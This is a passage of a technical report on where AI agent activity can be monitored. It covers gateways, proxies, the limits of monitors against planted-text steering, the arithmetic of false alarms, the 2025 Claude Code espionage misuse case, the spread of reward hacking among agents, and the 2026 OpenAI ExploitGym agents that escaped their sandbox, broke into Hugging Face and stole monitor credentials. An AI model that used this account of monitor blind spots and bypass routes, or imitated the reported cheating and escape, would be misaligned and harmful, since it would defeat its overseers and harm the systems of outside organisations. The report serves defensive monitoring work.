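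Recognising the kind of task does not show whether the agent is misbehaving. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected traffic from 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing methods of telling harmful runs from harmless ones. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the harmful runs, although all 13 were more than 90% accurate. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 harmful ones, so labelling every run harmless would also have been 90% accurate.

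Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website but never caught an agent writing malicious code or trying to escape a sandbox. Attacking a website changes the traffic because it involves scanning the site and sending it unusual requests, while writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code.

One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 harmful runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get about 100 false alarms daily. The methods were trained on runs of the same tasks, so they might do worse on new tasks.

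### Traffic to approved services

Suppose hidden text leads a firm's coding agent to upload the firm's code to an attacker's project on GitHub. The firm's network record would show a connection to GitHub, which the agent makes every day. The attacker's project and the firm's have the same address, and encryption hides the project's name. Blocking GitHub would stop the upload, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job.

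It can be difficult to tell whether network traffic comes from an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that network records do not show which program opened a connection, and that some model providers share a delivery network with unrelated services. It also describes "behavioural twins", programs that act like an agent but contact a non-AI service. In its tests, two detection rules that relied only on the pattern of processes and connections wrongly flagged every twin.

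Alerts on destination and volume can still catch some problems:

- a connection to a server that the firm's agents have never used
- scanning, in which one machine tries to contact many others (an alert of this kind led OpenAI's staff to its agents' message board in June 2026)
- an upload of several gigabytes from a machine that normally sends far less
- a direct connection to a model provider from a machine that should be using the gateway

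A stolen password is only a few bytes long, so an alert based on traffic volume would miss it. Large uploads to the model provider are also normal, because the harness resends the history with each request.

### How a model gateway works

A model gateway sits between the harness and the model provider. In Anthropic's description, a request passes through it in four steps:

1. The harness sends the prompt to the gateway's address, with a credential that the gateway issued to the developer.
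2. The gateway checks the credential and applies the firm's rules on access and spending.
3. It forwards the prompt to the provider with the firm's own credential, which the developer never holds.
4. It passes the reply back to the harness, which runs any tool call.

The gateway does not have to break any encryption, because the harness opens an encrypted connection to the gateway itself, and the gateway opens another one to the provider.

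A gateway that can read every prompt may not store any of them. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway*, the manual for a gateway that firms can run themselves, states that the gateway does not store prompts or replies. By default, the gateway sends the firm the developer's identity, the model, the number of tokens and the response time. The firm can also choose to collect logs and traces, which may include commands and file paths. With the default settings, the firm could see that our coding agent made forty requests, but not that it deleted a test.

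### How a tool gateway works

A tool gateway sits between an agent and its MCP servers. *GatewayBench* (2026), a comparison of seven such products, describes it as a single endpoint that gathers the tools of several servers and presents them to the model. A call typically goes like this:

1. The agent asks which tools are available. The gateway returns a list or, in some designs, a few special tools for finding the others.
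2. The agent sends a tool call, and the gateway checks who is calling and whether the rules allow it.
3. The gateway forwards the call to the right server, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve.
4. The server returns its result through the gateway, which can log the caller, tool, arguments and result.

The extra step gives the firm a place to block an action, but it can also slow the agent down, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes.

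Some gateways may record less now that MCP has changed. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version requires two headers, short labels sent ahead of the main message. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they contain the type of operation and the name of the tool or resource. A gateway can therefore route and count calls without opening the message, but a log of only these headers might show that an agent sent an e-mail and not who received it.

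Tool names are even less informative in Code Mode, a feature from the network company Cloudflare. It replaces all the tools with two, one for searching and one for running code that the agent writes. A record of which tool the agent chose would show almost nothing about what it did, so a monitor would have to read the code or record the calls that the code makes.

### Decryption at a company proxy

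Many firms already run a proxy that decrypts their employees' web traffic. According to *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026), when Codex tries to reach OpenAI, the proxy intercepts the connection and presents its own certificate, a digital document used to verify a server's identity. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server and relays data between it and Codex.

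TLS inspection works only if the program trusts the firm's certificate. Anthropic says that Claude Code trusts it if it is in the operating system's list of trusted certificates. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code* describes cases where Claude Code still rejects it. Some of these cases may involve older installations that don't read that list.

| | Decrypting proxy | Model gateway | Tool gateway |
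|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent addresses its request | The real server | The gateway | The gateway |
| Traffic it can cover | Web traffic from browsers, scripts and agents on the firm's network | Calls to models | Calls to MCP servers |
| What it can record | Contents of the web requests it decrypts | Prompts, replies, and tool results sent to the model | Tool calls, arguments and results |
| What it misses | Work on the laptop and traffic it can't decrypt | Effects that never appear in a prompt or reply | The developer's request, and actions by other routes |

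The proxy covers more kinds of traffic, but someone has to identify the relevant requests. Cloudflare explains that MCP has no fixed web address, so a direct connection to a tool server can look like any other web request. The company first searched its logs for addresses containing "mcp". PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* reports that this missed servers at ordinary addresses and could flag unrelated ones. A decrypting proxy can also search messages for MCP commands such as `tools/call`.

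### The argument for monitoring at the gateway

Callahan argues in *Agent Observability Belongs at the Gateway* that the model gateway is the most important place to observe agents. Client-side logs can be missing, incomplete or turned off, while an agent has to return to its model after every few steps. The argument has three premises: all serious agents pass through the gateway, monitoring there needs no change to the agents, and the gateway receives prompts and tool calls together.

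If all three held, the firm would have a single record outside the agents' reach. That record could also cover models from several companies, which no single provider can offer.

The first premise holds only if the firm closes every other way out, much as Anderson required that a system always invoke its reference monitor. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that installing its gateway does not do this, so someone with a personal key can still call the provider directly. Automated pipelines have to call the provider directly, because signing in to the gateway requires a person with a browser. The agents in these pipelines run unattended, which gives a firm particular reason to monitor them.

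The firm could block connections to Anthropic from every machine except the gateway. However, Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly for some checks, including a safety check on web addresses, and these would fail unless the firm changed its settings.

Even then, agents could reach a model by other routes. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes resellers that offer hundreds of models through one address, and relays that can use any address. Most agents can switch between these routes by changing one setting. The study's catalogue of model services has 184 entries and would need constant updates to serve as a blocklist. It is safer to run agents in a workspace that can reach only the gateway and a few named hosts. A model running inside that workspace would still bypass the gateway, since it needs no outside connection.

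Tool gateways have the same weakness. *Mandato* (2026) proposes addressing this by having tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. This works for servers that the firm controls or whose owners agree to it. But our coding agent would probably upload its changes by running Git in a shell. That upload would not be an MCP call, so the tool gateway would not record it.

Traffic from hosted agents may never cross the company's network. In a Claude Code cloud session, the agent contacts its model and GitHub from Anthropic's machines, so the office network carries only the developer's connection to the session. The company's network monitor can also miss traffic from a laptop on a home network unless that traffic goes through the office.

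The second premise is mostly true. The firm can often add a gateway by changing the address the harness sends its requests to, without touching the agent's code. But someone has to make that change on every machine and stop developers from reversing it.

Monitoring without changes to the agent also limits what the gateway can do. Anthropic advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them, because Claude Code may stop working properly if a gateway rewrites or removes parts of a message. Claude Code also stalls if the gateway holds back a reply until it is complete. A firm would therefore have trouble using the gateway to remove passwords from prompts or to check a whole reply before the harness receives it. The gateway can still refuse a request.

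The third premise is true of the model gateway, but the gateway has the same blind spots as the provider because it receives only the harness's version of the tool results. Unlike the provider, it also cannot read Codex's reasoning, which passes through encrypted. The tool gateway handles the actual call to a remote server but does not receive the developer's request that led to the call.

Callahan accepts that the model gateway is not enough, since it cannot show whether a command changed a file or whether a colleague merged the pull request. Callahan proposes using shared identifiers to combine the gateway's log with records from the machine, the tools and the code host.

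Claude Code sends an identifier for each subagent with its requests, which can help a firm work out which agent sent a request. It can also report which tools ran and for how long, though this reporting is off by default when the gateway is at a custom address. But another program could copy these fields, and a sign-in to Anthropic's gateway identifies only the developer. The firm can use the gateway's log to trace a request to a developer's account, but it needs other evidence to establish which agent sent it.

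## Which points can see an agent steered from outside

Even when a firm's logs establish which agent sent a request, they may not show whose wishes the agent was following. External steering is influence on an agent's actions by someone or something other than the party it should serve. It can come from:

- text that an outsider has planted in a web page, e-mail or file the agent reads
- a person who misuses the agent, such as a thief with a stolen login or a customer who lies to the model about the purpose of the work
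- messages or finished work from other agents

Misuse fits the definition awkwardly, because the agent does what its user wants. The user is an outside influence to the provider whose rules they are breaking, or to a firm whose login they stole. Misuse also affects which records anyone can trust, because the user may control the whole client side.

With planted text, the people at both ends of the agent are honest. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a way around authorisation, because the agent acts on words from a web page with the authority of the person who started it. They recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. As with agent 7 and the customer list, the chain of authority looks normal when planted text steers a run, so the evidence is in the record of where the content came from.

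### Why fixed patterns miss it

In an adaptive trajectory, later steps depend on earlier results. Most legitimate agent work is adaptive. Our coding agent, for example, has to read the error before it can choose a file to open. A steered agent adapts in the same way. If a planted instruction is to find a password, the agent may list a folder, open the most promising file and try another if the password isn't there.

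A fixed pattern is a rule that matches a particular list of events, so its author has to know the events in advance. If an agent has three sensible options at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and a rule written for one of them misses the rest. A looser rule would match more steered runs, but also more runs that were not steered, because agents routinely open settings files and upload things.

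Fixed rules work when every way of causing the harm involves the same unusual event. AgentSpy's rules caught its test case of data theft because the script had to open a private key and contact a server that was not on the task's list. The theft would have been much harder for the rules to detect if the server had been on the list.

### One steered run at the four points

Suppose our coding agent is fixing the failing test and looks up a library's documentation on a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opening a configuration file that contains a database password and posting the file's contents to a project on a code-hosting site the firm has approved. The table assumes that the harness stores full content and that the network observer cannot decrypt traffic.

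| Step | Client side | Provider | Tool endpoint | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a fix | The request | The request | Nothing | A connection to the provider |
| The agent reads the page | The command and the page's text | The page's text, as a tool result | The page's host logs a visit | A connection to the page's host |
| The agent opens the configuration file | The tool call and the opened file | The tool call and the file's contents | Nothing | A slightly larger request to the provider |
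| The agent posts the contents | The command and the connection | The tool call and the result the harness reports | The approved site logs the account, the time and the text | A connection to an approved site |
| Missing link | Who controls the project that received the text | Whether the firm allows the transfer, and whether it really happened | Where the text came from and why the agent sent it | What connects the visits, including the file |

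The provider and the client side each hold the whole sequence, from the page the agent read to the post it made. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out arguments and results, so the client side loses most of that sequence under them. The approved site might recognise that the text looks like a password, but it has no record of the page that led to the post. On the network, the run looks like visits to ordinary websites.

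A monitor can't tell from the sequence alone that the agent was steered, because the developer might have asked it to post that file. The two cases differ in where the request came from. The prompt presents the page's text as a tool result and the developer's words as a user message, so a monitor can check whether anything the developer wrote calls for the post. This check is harder if the instruction came from a skill, because a transcript may present a skill's text as if the user had typed it.

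### The limits of a partial record

Each observation point records only the part of an agent's trajectory that reaches it, so different trajectories can leave the same record. In an encrypted network record, for instance, posting a password file can look the same as posting a bug report of equal length.

It is possible to calculate how much a projection limits any monitor that relies on it. Let P be the probability distribution of a point's records over normal runs, and Q the distribution over steered runs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set A of records:

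TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

TV is 0 if the two kinds of run produce records with the same probabilities, and 1 if no record can come from both. The limit on a monitor follows in four steps:

1. A monitor has some set A of records that trigger an alert.
2. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A).
3. The average of the two rates is ½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)], which equals ½[1 − (Q(A) − P(A))].
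4. Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV, so the average error is at least (1 − TV)/2.

A monitor reaches this minimum if it raises an alert for exactly those records that are more likely in steered runs than in normal ones. Suppose a network log shows only whether a run contacted an unfamiliar site, which happens in 5% of normal runs and 25% of steered ones. TV is then 0.20, so no monitor using this log can have an average error below 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

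Adding a second log can raise TV but cannot lower it. Any monitor that works on the first log also works on the pair, because it can ignore the second log, so the best monitor for the pair is at least as good as the best one for the first log alone. This is the data-processing inequality. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* expresses the same idea in reverse, as the extra risk from forgetting information.

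Two logs together can reveal every altered run even when neither log alone reveals any. Suppose a harness log contains the command an agent declared, and the operating system's log contains the command that actually ran. Each command is either X or Y, and the two match in every honest run and in no altered run.

| Declared, executed | Honest runs | Altered runs |
|---|---|---|
| X, X | 50% | 0% |
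| Y, Y | 50% | 0% |
| X, Y | 0% | 50% |
| Y, X | 0% | 50% |

Each log on its own contains X half the time and Y half the time, whether the run is honest or altered. The TV for a single log is therefore 0, and a monitor that reads only one log can only guess. For the two logs together, the TV is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0, because the logs differ exactly when the run was altered.

Livewire relied on the same principle when it compared two lists of running programs. Kovrr's *Single-Agent Monitoring Records Nodes, Not Edges* (2026) applies it to agents and argues that disagreements between records are the most informative part of monitoring. Examples are an action an agent reported but the service never logged, and a logged call that no agent reported. Kovrr sells software that joins such records, but the calculation supports the basic point.

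Looking for disagreements between logs would not expose the planted-text run, however. The agent declares that it is posting the file and then does so, so the logs agree. Joining the logs still helps, because the client side has the page and the file, and the approved site can identify the owner of the project that the agent posted to.

### When more information does not help

The formula describes the best possible monitor, one that knows how often each record occurs in normal and steered runs. Nobody knows those frequencies for attacks that have not happened yet. A real monitor may therefore do worse with a longer record than with a shorter one, even though the longer record contains more evidence.

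Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found signs of this in attacks spread over several sessions. In one type, an agent lists files in the first session, reads a configuration file in the next, then summarises the credentials, and finally sends a "report" to an outside address. One monitor judged each session separately, and another received the messages from all the sessions in a single prompt. The first caught all 26 attacks and the second caught 23. On a harder set, where individual sessions contained less evidence of an attack, the first caught 14 and the second caught 13.

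The longest log in the first set filled only about 15% of the model's context window, so the full-log monitor had room for everything. Azarafrooz blames dilution, with a few relevant messages lost among many routine ones. A third monitor read at most 50 entries, selected because they were unusual for the agent's role. It was the only monitor whose detection rate held up on both sets. The experiment used only 26 attacks and models from a single company, so it cannot support a precise ranking of the monitors. The results suggest that a firm should select entries from its joined records before giving them to a model.

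Azarafrooz also uses the data-processing inequality to argue for monitoring prompts instead of later logs. An attacker's goal shapes the prompts, the prompts shape the actions, and the actions produce the logs. Each stage can lose information about the goal, so the prompts should reveal at least as much about it as the actions or logs do.

This argument holds only if the goal affects the logs solely through the prompts and the logged results don't affect later prompts. In an adaptive attack, the result of one step affects the next prompt, so prompts and results together can reveal more than the prompts alone. Planted text is another exception because it arrives in a tool result, and the user's messages may contain no trace of the attacker's goal. The argument is therefore a good reason to record prompts but a weak reason to leave out the logs.

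### The arithmetic of rare attacks

A monitor with a low average error rate can still be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent runs, of which 10 are steered, and its monitor catches 90% of steered runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. The monitor raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

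Axelsson (1999) made this argument about ordinary computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is a detector's limiting factor. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would remove 900 false ones.

Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each has the same error rates as before and their errors are independent, both catch a steered run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both wrongly flag a normal run with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

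| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent monitors that must agree | About 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| The same, but the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | About 8 | About 100 | 7% |

The last row shows how quickly the benefit disappears when false alarms are correlated. If two copies of the same model read the same transcript and one flags a legitimate but unusual job, the other probably will too. Correlated misses are also a problem. A firm might send an alert when either monitor flags a job, so that each can catch what the other misses, but it gains little if the same attacks get past both. In Azarafrooz's test, both readers used models from the same family, and both lost nearly half their detections on the harder set.

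Monitors that read different evidence are more likely to make independent errors. A firm could pair a model that reads transcripts with fixed rules that check the operating system's log. Some errors would still coincide. An authorised security test, for example, looks suspicious in the transcript and produces suspicious connections. The firm would have to measure how often its monitors are wrong together on ordinary work, because it cannot calculate this from their separate error rates.

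### Misuse by a person: the espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a person steering agents. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. The group, which Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

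The attackers controlled Claude through their own program. It divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, tracked progress across sessions, and used the results of earlier requests to form later ones. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. Humans chose the targets and approved the major steps, while Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

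The operation adapted as it went, and no single request had to reveal its purpose. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, a rate Anthropic calls physically impossible for human operators. Claude also took in far more data than it produced in text, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a person. A monitor can measure such rates and volumes without reading any content, though a busy agent doing legitimate work can produce high ones too.

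The records were divided among parties with very different interests:

- The attackers controlled the client side, including the program that held the overall plan.
- Anthropic had the requests, replies and accounts. It notes that it has visibility only into the use of Claude, so any work with other models was out of its reach.
- Each victim had whatever its own systems logged, but no access to the sessions or to what happened at the other targets.

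Even Anthropic's record was unreliable about results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. If the transcript reported a successful login, an investigator would therefore need to check it against the victim's own log.

Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. As the provider, it was the only party whose records spanned all the targets. This is a single case described by the company that caught it, so it can't be used to estimate how many similar campaigns providers miss.

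### Comparing accounts as the attack happens

Ten days is quick for an investigation but slow for prevention. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested whether a provider could join evidence from different accounts in real time. They built an agent team that split hacking exercises into narrow tasks, then hid its sessions in a much larger stream of harmless ones. Their monitor works in four steps:

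1. A language model scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a group of similar requests from any account.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious members.
4. If the new request scores high enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a second model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

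The comparison monitor scored each conversation separately. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 75.0% of attack campaigns and interrupted 2.72% of harmless conversations. The joined monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns, with false-alarm rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the joined monitor caught 65.8% and the comparison monitor caught 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%.

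The joined monitor was better in both settings and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, it would wrongly interrupt about 14,700 conversations in every million. Harmful traffic was also far more common in the tests than in the example of ten steered runs in a million, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the amount of harmless traffic grows. Their method looks more useful for choosing which conversations deserve a closer look than for refusing requests automatically.

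A simpler design tracks each user's requests over time, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this depends on a stable account or identifier. Grouping requests by meaning makes the monitor less dependent on one.

### Planted text: single messages against whole sequences

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. In others, a tool result contained planted instructions. The scores below are for one of the models tested. Each is the probability that the monitor ranks a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

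| What the monitor reads and judges | Job divided into requests | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, judging the action in it | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The whole sequence, judging the intent of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The whole sequence, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reading the whole sequence helped with divided jobs, as expected. With planted text, the result depended on what the monitor had to judge. The monitor that judged the conversation's intent did little better than chance, probably because the harmless runs the researchers chose also contained planted instructions, although in those runs the agent refused them and finished the user's task. A monitor that reacts to hostile text will flag both kinds of run, while one that judges the agent's actions can tell whether the agent obeyed.

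This is a reason for firms not to rely only on scanners that look for planted instructions, such as the ones Microsoft connects to an agent's hooks. A scanner can block a hostile page before the agent reads it. But if many pages contain planted instructions and agents ignore most of them, the alerts are little help in identifying which agents have been steered.

Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. In each harmful run, they marked a window from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carried out the final goal, and counted a detection as well timed only if the first alert fell inside it. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, the monitor that judged the latest action had well-timed detections in 95% of the planted-text runs but only 43% of the divided jobs, where the best monitor reached 50%. Most of the badly timed alerts came too early, often at preparatory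 steps that caused no harm themselves.

A 10% limit on false alarms is generous, since it would allow 100,000 of them in a million harmless runs. A single model also generated all the agents' responses and simulated the tools, so real runs may be harder to judge. The comparison between monitors is more informative than their scores.

All these monitors need the transcript, so they can run at the provider, in the harness, or at a gateway that reads the contents. A code-hosting site or a network operator could not use them because it doesn't have the transcript.

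### Influence from other agents

An agent can also be steered unintentionally by another agent's bad example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that measured how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions banned tricks aimed at the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke those rules to pass the faulty test.

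In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated as well, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Agents running the same model alone cheated 7% of the time.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that told them code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The approval that later appeared in the file seems to have acted as permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning.

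Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256, in which each agent read the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of these submissions had a label, so the example alone spread the behaviour. On the second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Detecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file still cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. A warning from an honest agent cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 when the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated after a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat.

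When they could see an accepted cheat, every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how readily cheating can spread but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

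Other evidence points the same way, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which a shared library automatically published every accepted proof, and agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents on OpenAI's message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat when they found it. If so, the board may have encouraged their cheating more than it caused it.

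If a firm ran a team like Vaid's, each observation point would hold a different part of the evidence:

- The test runner is the tool endpoint, and its log would record a cheat as a success.
- The agent's transcript would contain the code and the shared file it opened, so a monitor that knew the rules could recognise the cheat and find the example behind it.
- The shared store could log which agents wrote and opened each entry, which would let an investigator follow the spread from one agent to the next.
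- A network record would contain only traffic between the agents and the store.

A provider could also reconstruct the spread if all the agents used its models and their prompts included the shared file. Searching for copied text might not be enough, because in the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated had written its own code.

### What it takes to join the records

To join its records, the firm has to establish that the page visit, the opened file and the post all belong to the planted-text run. The simplest way is to use a shared identifier. The harness could give the run a number and attach it to every model request and tool call, and each service could store it. An investigator could then search all three logs for that number. Kovrr recommends giving each agent its own machine identity for the same reason.

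A script the agent starts might not pass the number on. Services should also store the number alongside an account they have verified, as with other audit fields that come from the agent's side.

Without a shared number, investigators have to estimate which events belong together. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) specifies a procedure for joining separate sessions of a suspected intrusion:

1. When a session ends, search for earlier sessions within a set period that share an identity or credential.
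2. Give each candidate a score that falls as the time between the sessions grows.
3. Raise the score if the events form a plausible progression. A session that lists files followed by one that retrieves them scores higher than two that list files.
4. Merge the sessions if the score passes a threshold.

The system evaluated in the paper does not include this procedure, so the procedure's error rate is unknown. If ten agents shared one credential, the first step would be a problem because legitimate sessions would use that credential too.

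Estimates based on time also need accurate clocks, because a slow clock at the approved site could make the post appear to come before the agent opened the file. Fast agents make this worse. At five operations per second, an uncertainty of two seconds either way leaves about 20 operations that could match a single entry in a service's log. Links between parent and child operations preserve the order without relying on clocks, but they usually stop at the boundary between companies.

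That boundary is the hardest part because it takes an agreement between companies as well as better software. The firm can combine its own harness, operating-system and gateway logs whenever it likes, but it needs the code-hosting site's help to learn who owns the project that received the password. The companies would have to settle which identifiers to store, how long to keep them, who may ask for a match, and how quickly the other side must reply. Without an agreement in place, they have to work this out during an incident, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026.

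Under an agreement, the firm could send the site just the run's number and the time of the post, rather than whole transcripts, and the site could reply that the project belongs to an account outside the firm. That would supply the information missing in the planted-text example without giving the site the agent's prompts or the firm anyone else's data.

Someone who deliberately misuses an agent has no reason to attach an honest identifier to anything. The provider's transcript may still contain the targets' names or addresses, because the agent needs them to do its work. The provider can use these to warn a target and say roughly when the activity took place, so the target can search its own logs for that period.

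## What each party saw when agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the provider, and Hugging Face, the target, had to match their records in this way, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI was testing them in a closed environment when they got out and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies had records of the intrusion, but for nine days neither could connect them.

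The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without its customer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat. Some reached the internet through the package store that also served as their message board, and found exposed Hugging Face logins online. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

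### Who noticed what, and when

The timeline below combines the account from OpenAI with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders | A network-scanning alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | Let the run continue |
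| July 5 | OpenAI's responders | An outage alert, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face | Related warning signs in its own security records | Cut off the intruder, then disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders | An alert about unusual use of the package store's cloud identities | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
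| July 20 | Both companies | Matching logins, a hostname and an outside account | Concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident |

OpenAI controlled the client side, the model's servers, the network and the package store, so it held records at all four observation points.

| Observation point | What it held | Alerts in the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Client side (OpenAI's harness and sandboxes) | Tool calls and their results | None |
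| Provider (OpenAI's model servers) | The agents' reasoning and replies | None |
| Tool endpoints (the package store, OpenAI's cloud services, Hugging Face) | Messages, requests, logins, file access | July 5, July 13 and July 19 |
| Network (OpenAI's research environment) | Scans and connections | June 27 |

All the alerts came from services and the network, which hold the least information about what an agent is trying to do. The agents' reasoning holds the most, but OpenAI's live monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on coding agents inside the company, and much less on research runs. OpenAI had a detailed record of the agents' purposes, but apparently nobody read it in time, so the incident doesn't show that services are a better place to monitor than the provider.

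Oversight can fail because nobody records an event, nobody connects the record to others that would explain it, or nobody acts on what they know. OpenAI had all three problems, but missing records were the smallest.

### Alerts that did not stop the agents

On June 27, OpenAI's responders had a correct explanation for the alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but they let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't say why, but network scanning probably looks less alarming during a test of hacking skills.

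The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, but the responders found evidence of this only on July 5. They then blocked the routes the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

These repairs addressed faults in the store's software but left in place a group of agents that had learned to cooperate and were looking for another way out. OpenAI now plans to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents to senior staff, even if the technical fault has already been fixed.

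The response on July 19 was much firmer but still slow compared with the agents. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials against the tool, but the theft put the monitor's independence at risk while people were still investigating its alert.

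Hugging Face was also slow to stop the agents. They first extracted data from its servers early on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut them off on Monday. Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security signals and by correlating those signals. However, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, reports that several layers of defence produced signals during the attack that nobody combined or raised in severity. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

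### Connecting the two companies' records

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered the system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

The July 19 alert came from later activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure and did not concern Hugging Face either. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

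Hugging Face had replaced two of the logins during its own response. Its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. A stolen login alone would have been weak evidence, because several intruders can find the same one on the internet. An unrelated intruder would be much less likely to have also used OpenAI's package store and that account.

Matching the two companies' records required them to cooperate, and it took one conversation once both knew what to compare. OpenAI could probably have found the link by itself four days earlier, on July 16, by searching its transcripts for Hugging Face's web address. It later used that search term when collecting transcripts for outside investigators. The search should have returned many transcripts from the attack on July 16 too, but someone would first have had to suspect OpenAI's own agents.

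### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

Hugging Face's platform logs covered only what the agents did on its systems. The agents had prepared the attack elsewhere. They had taken over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their base.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's description of how it reconstructed events:

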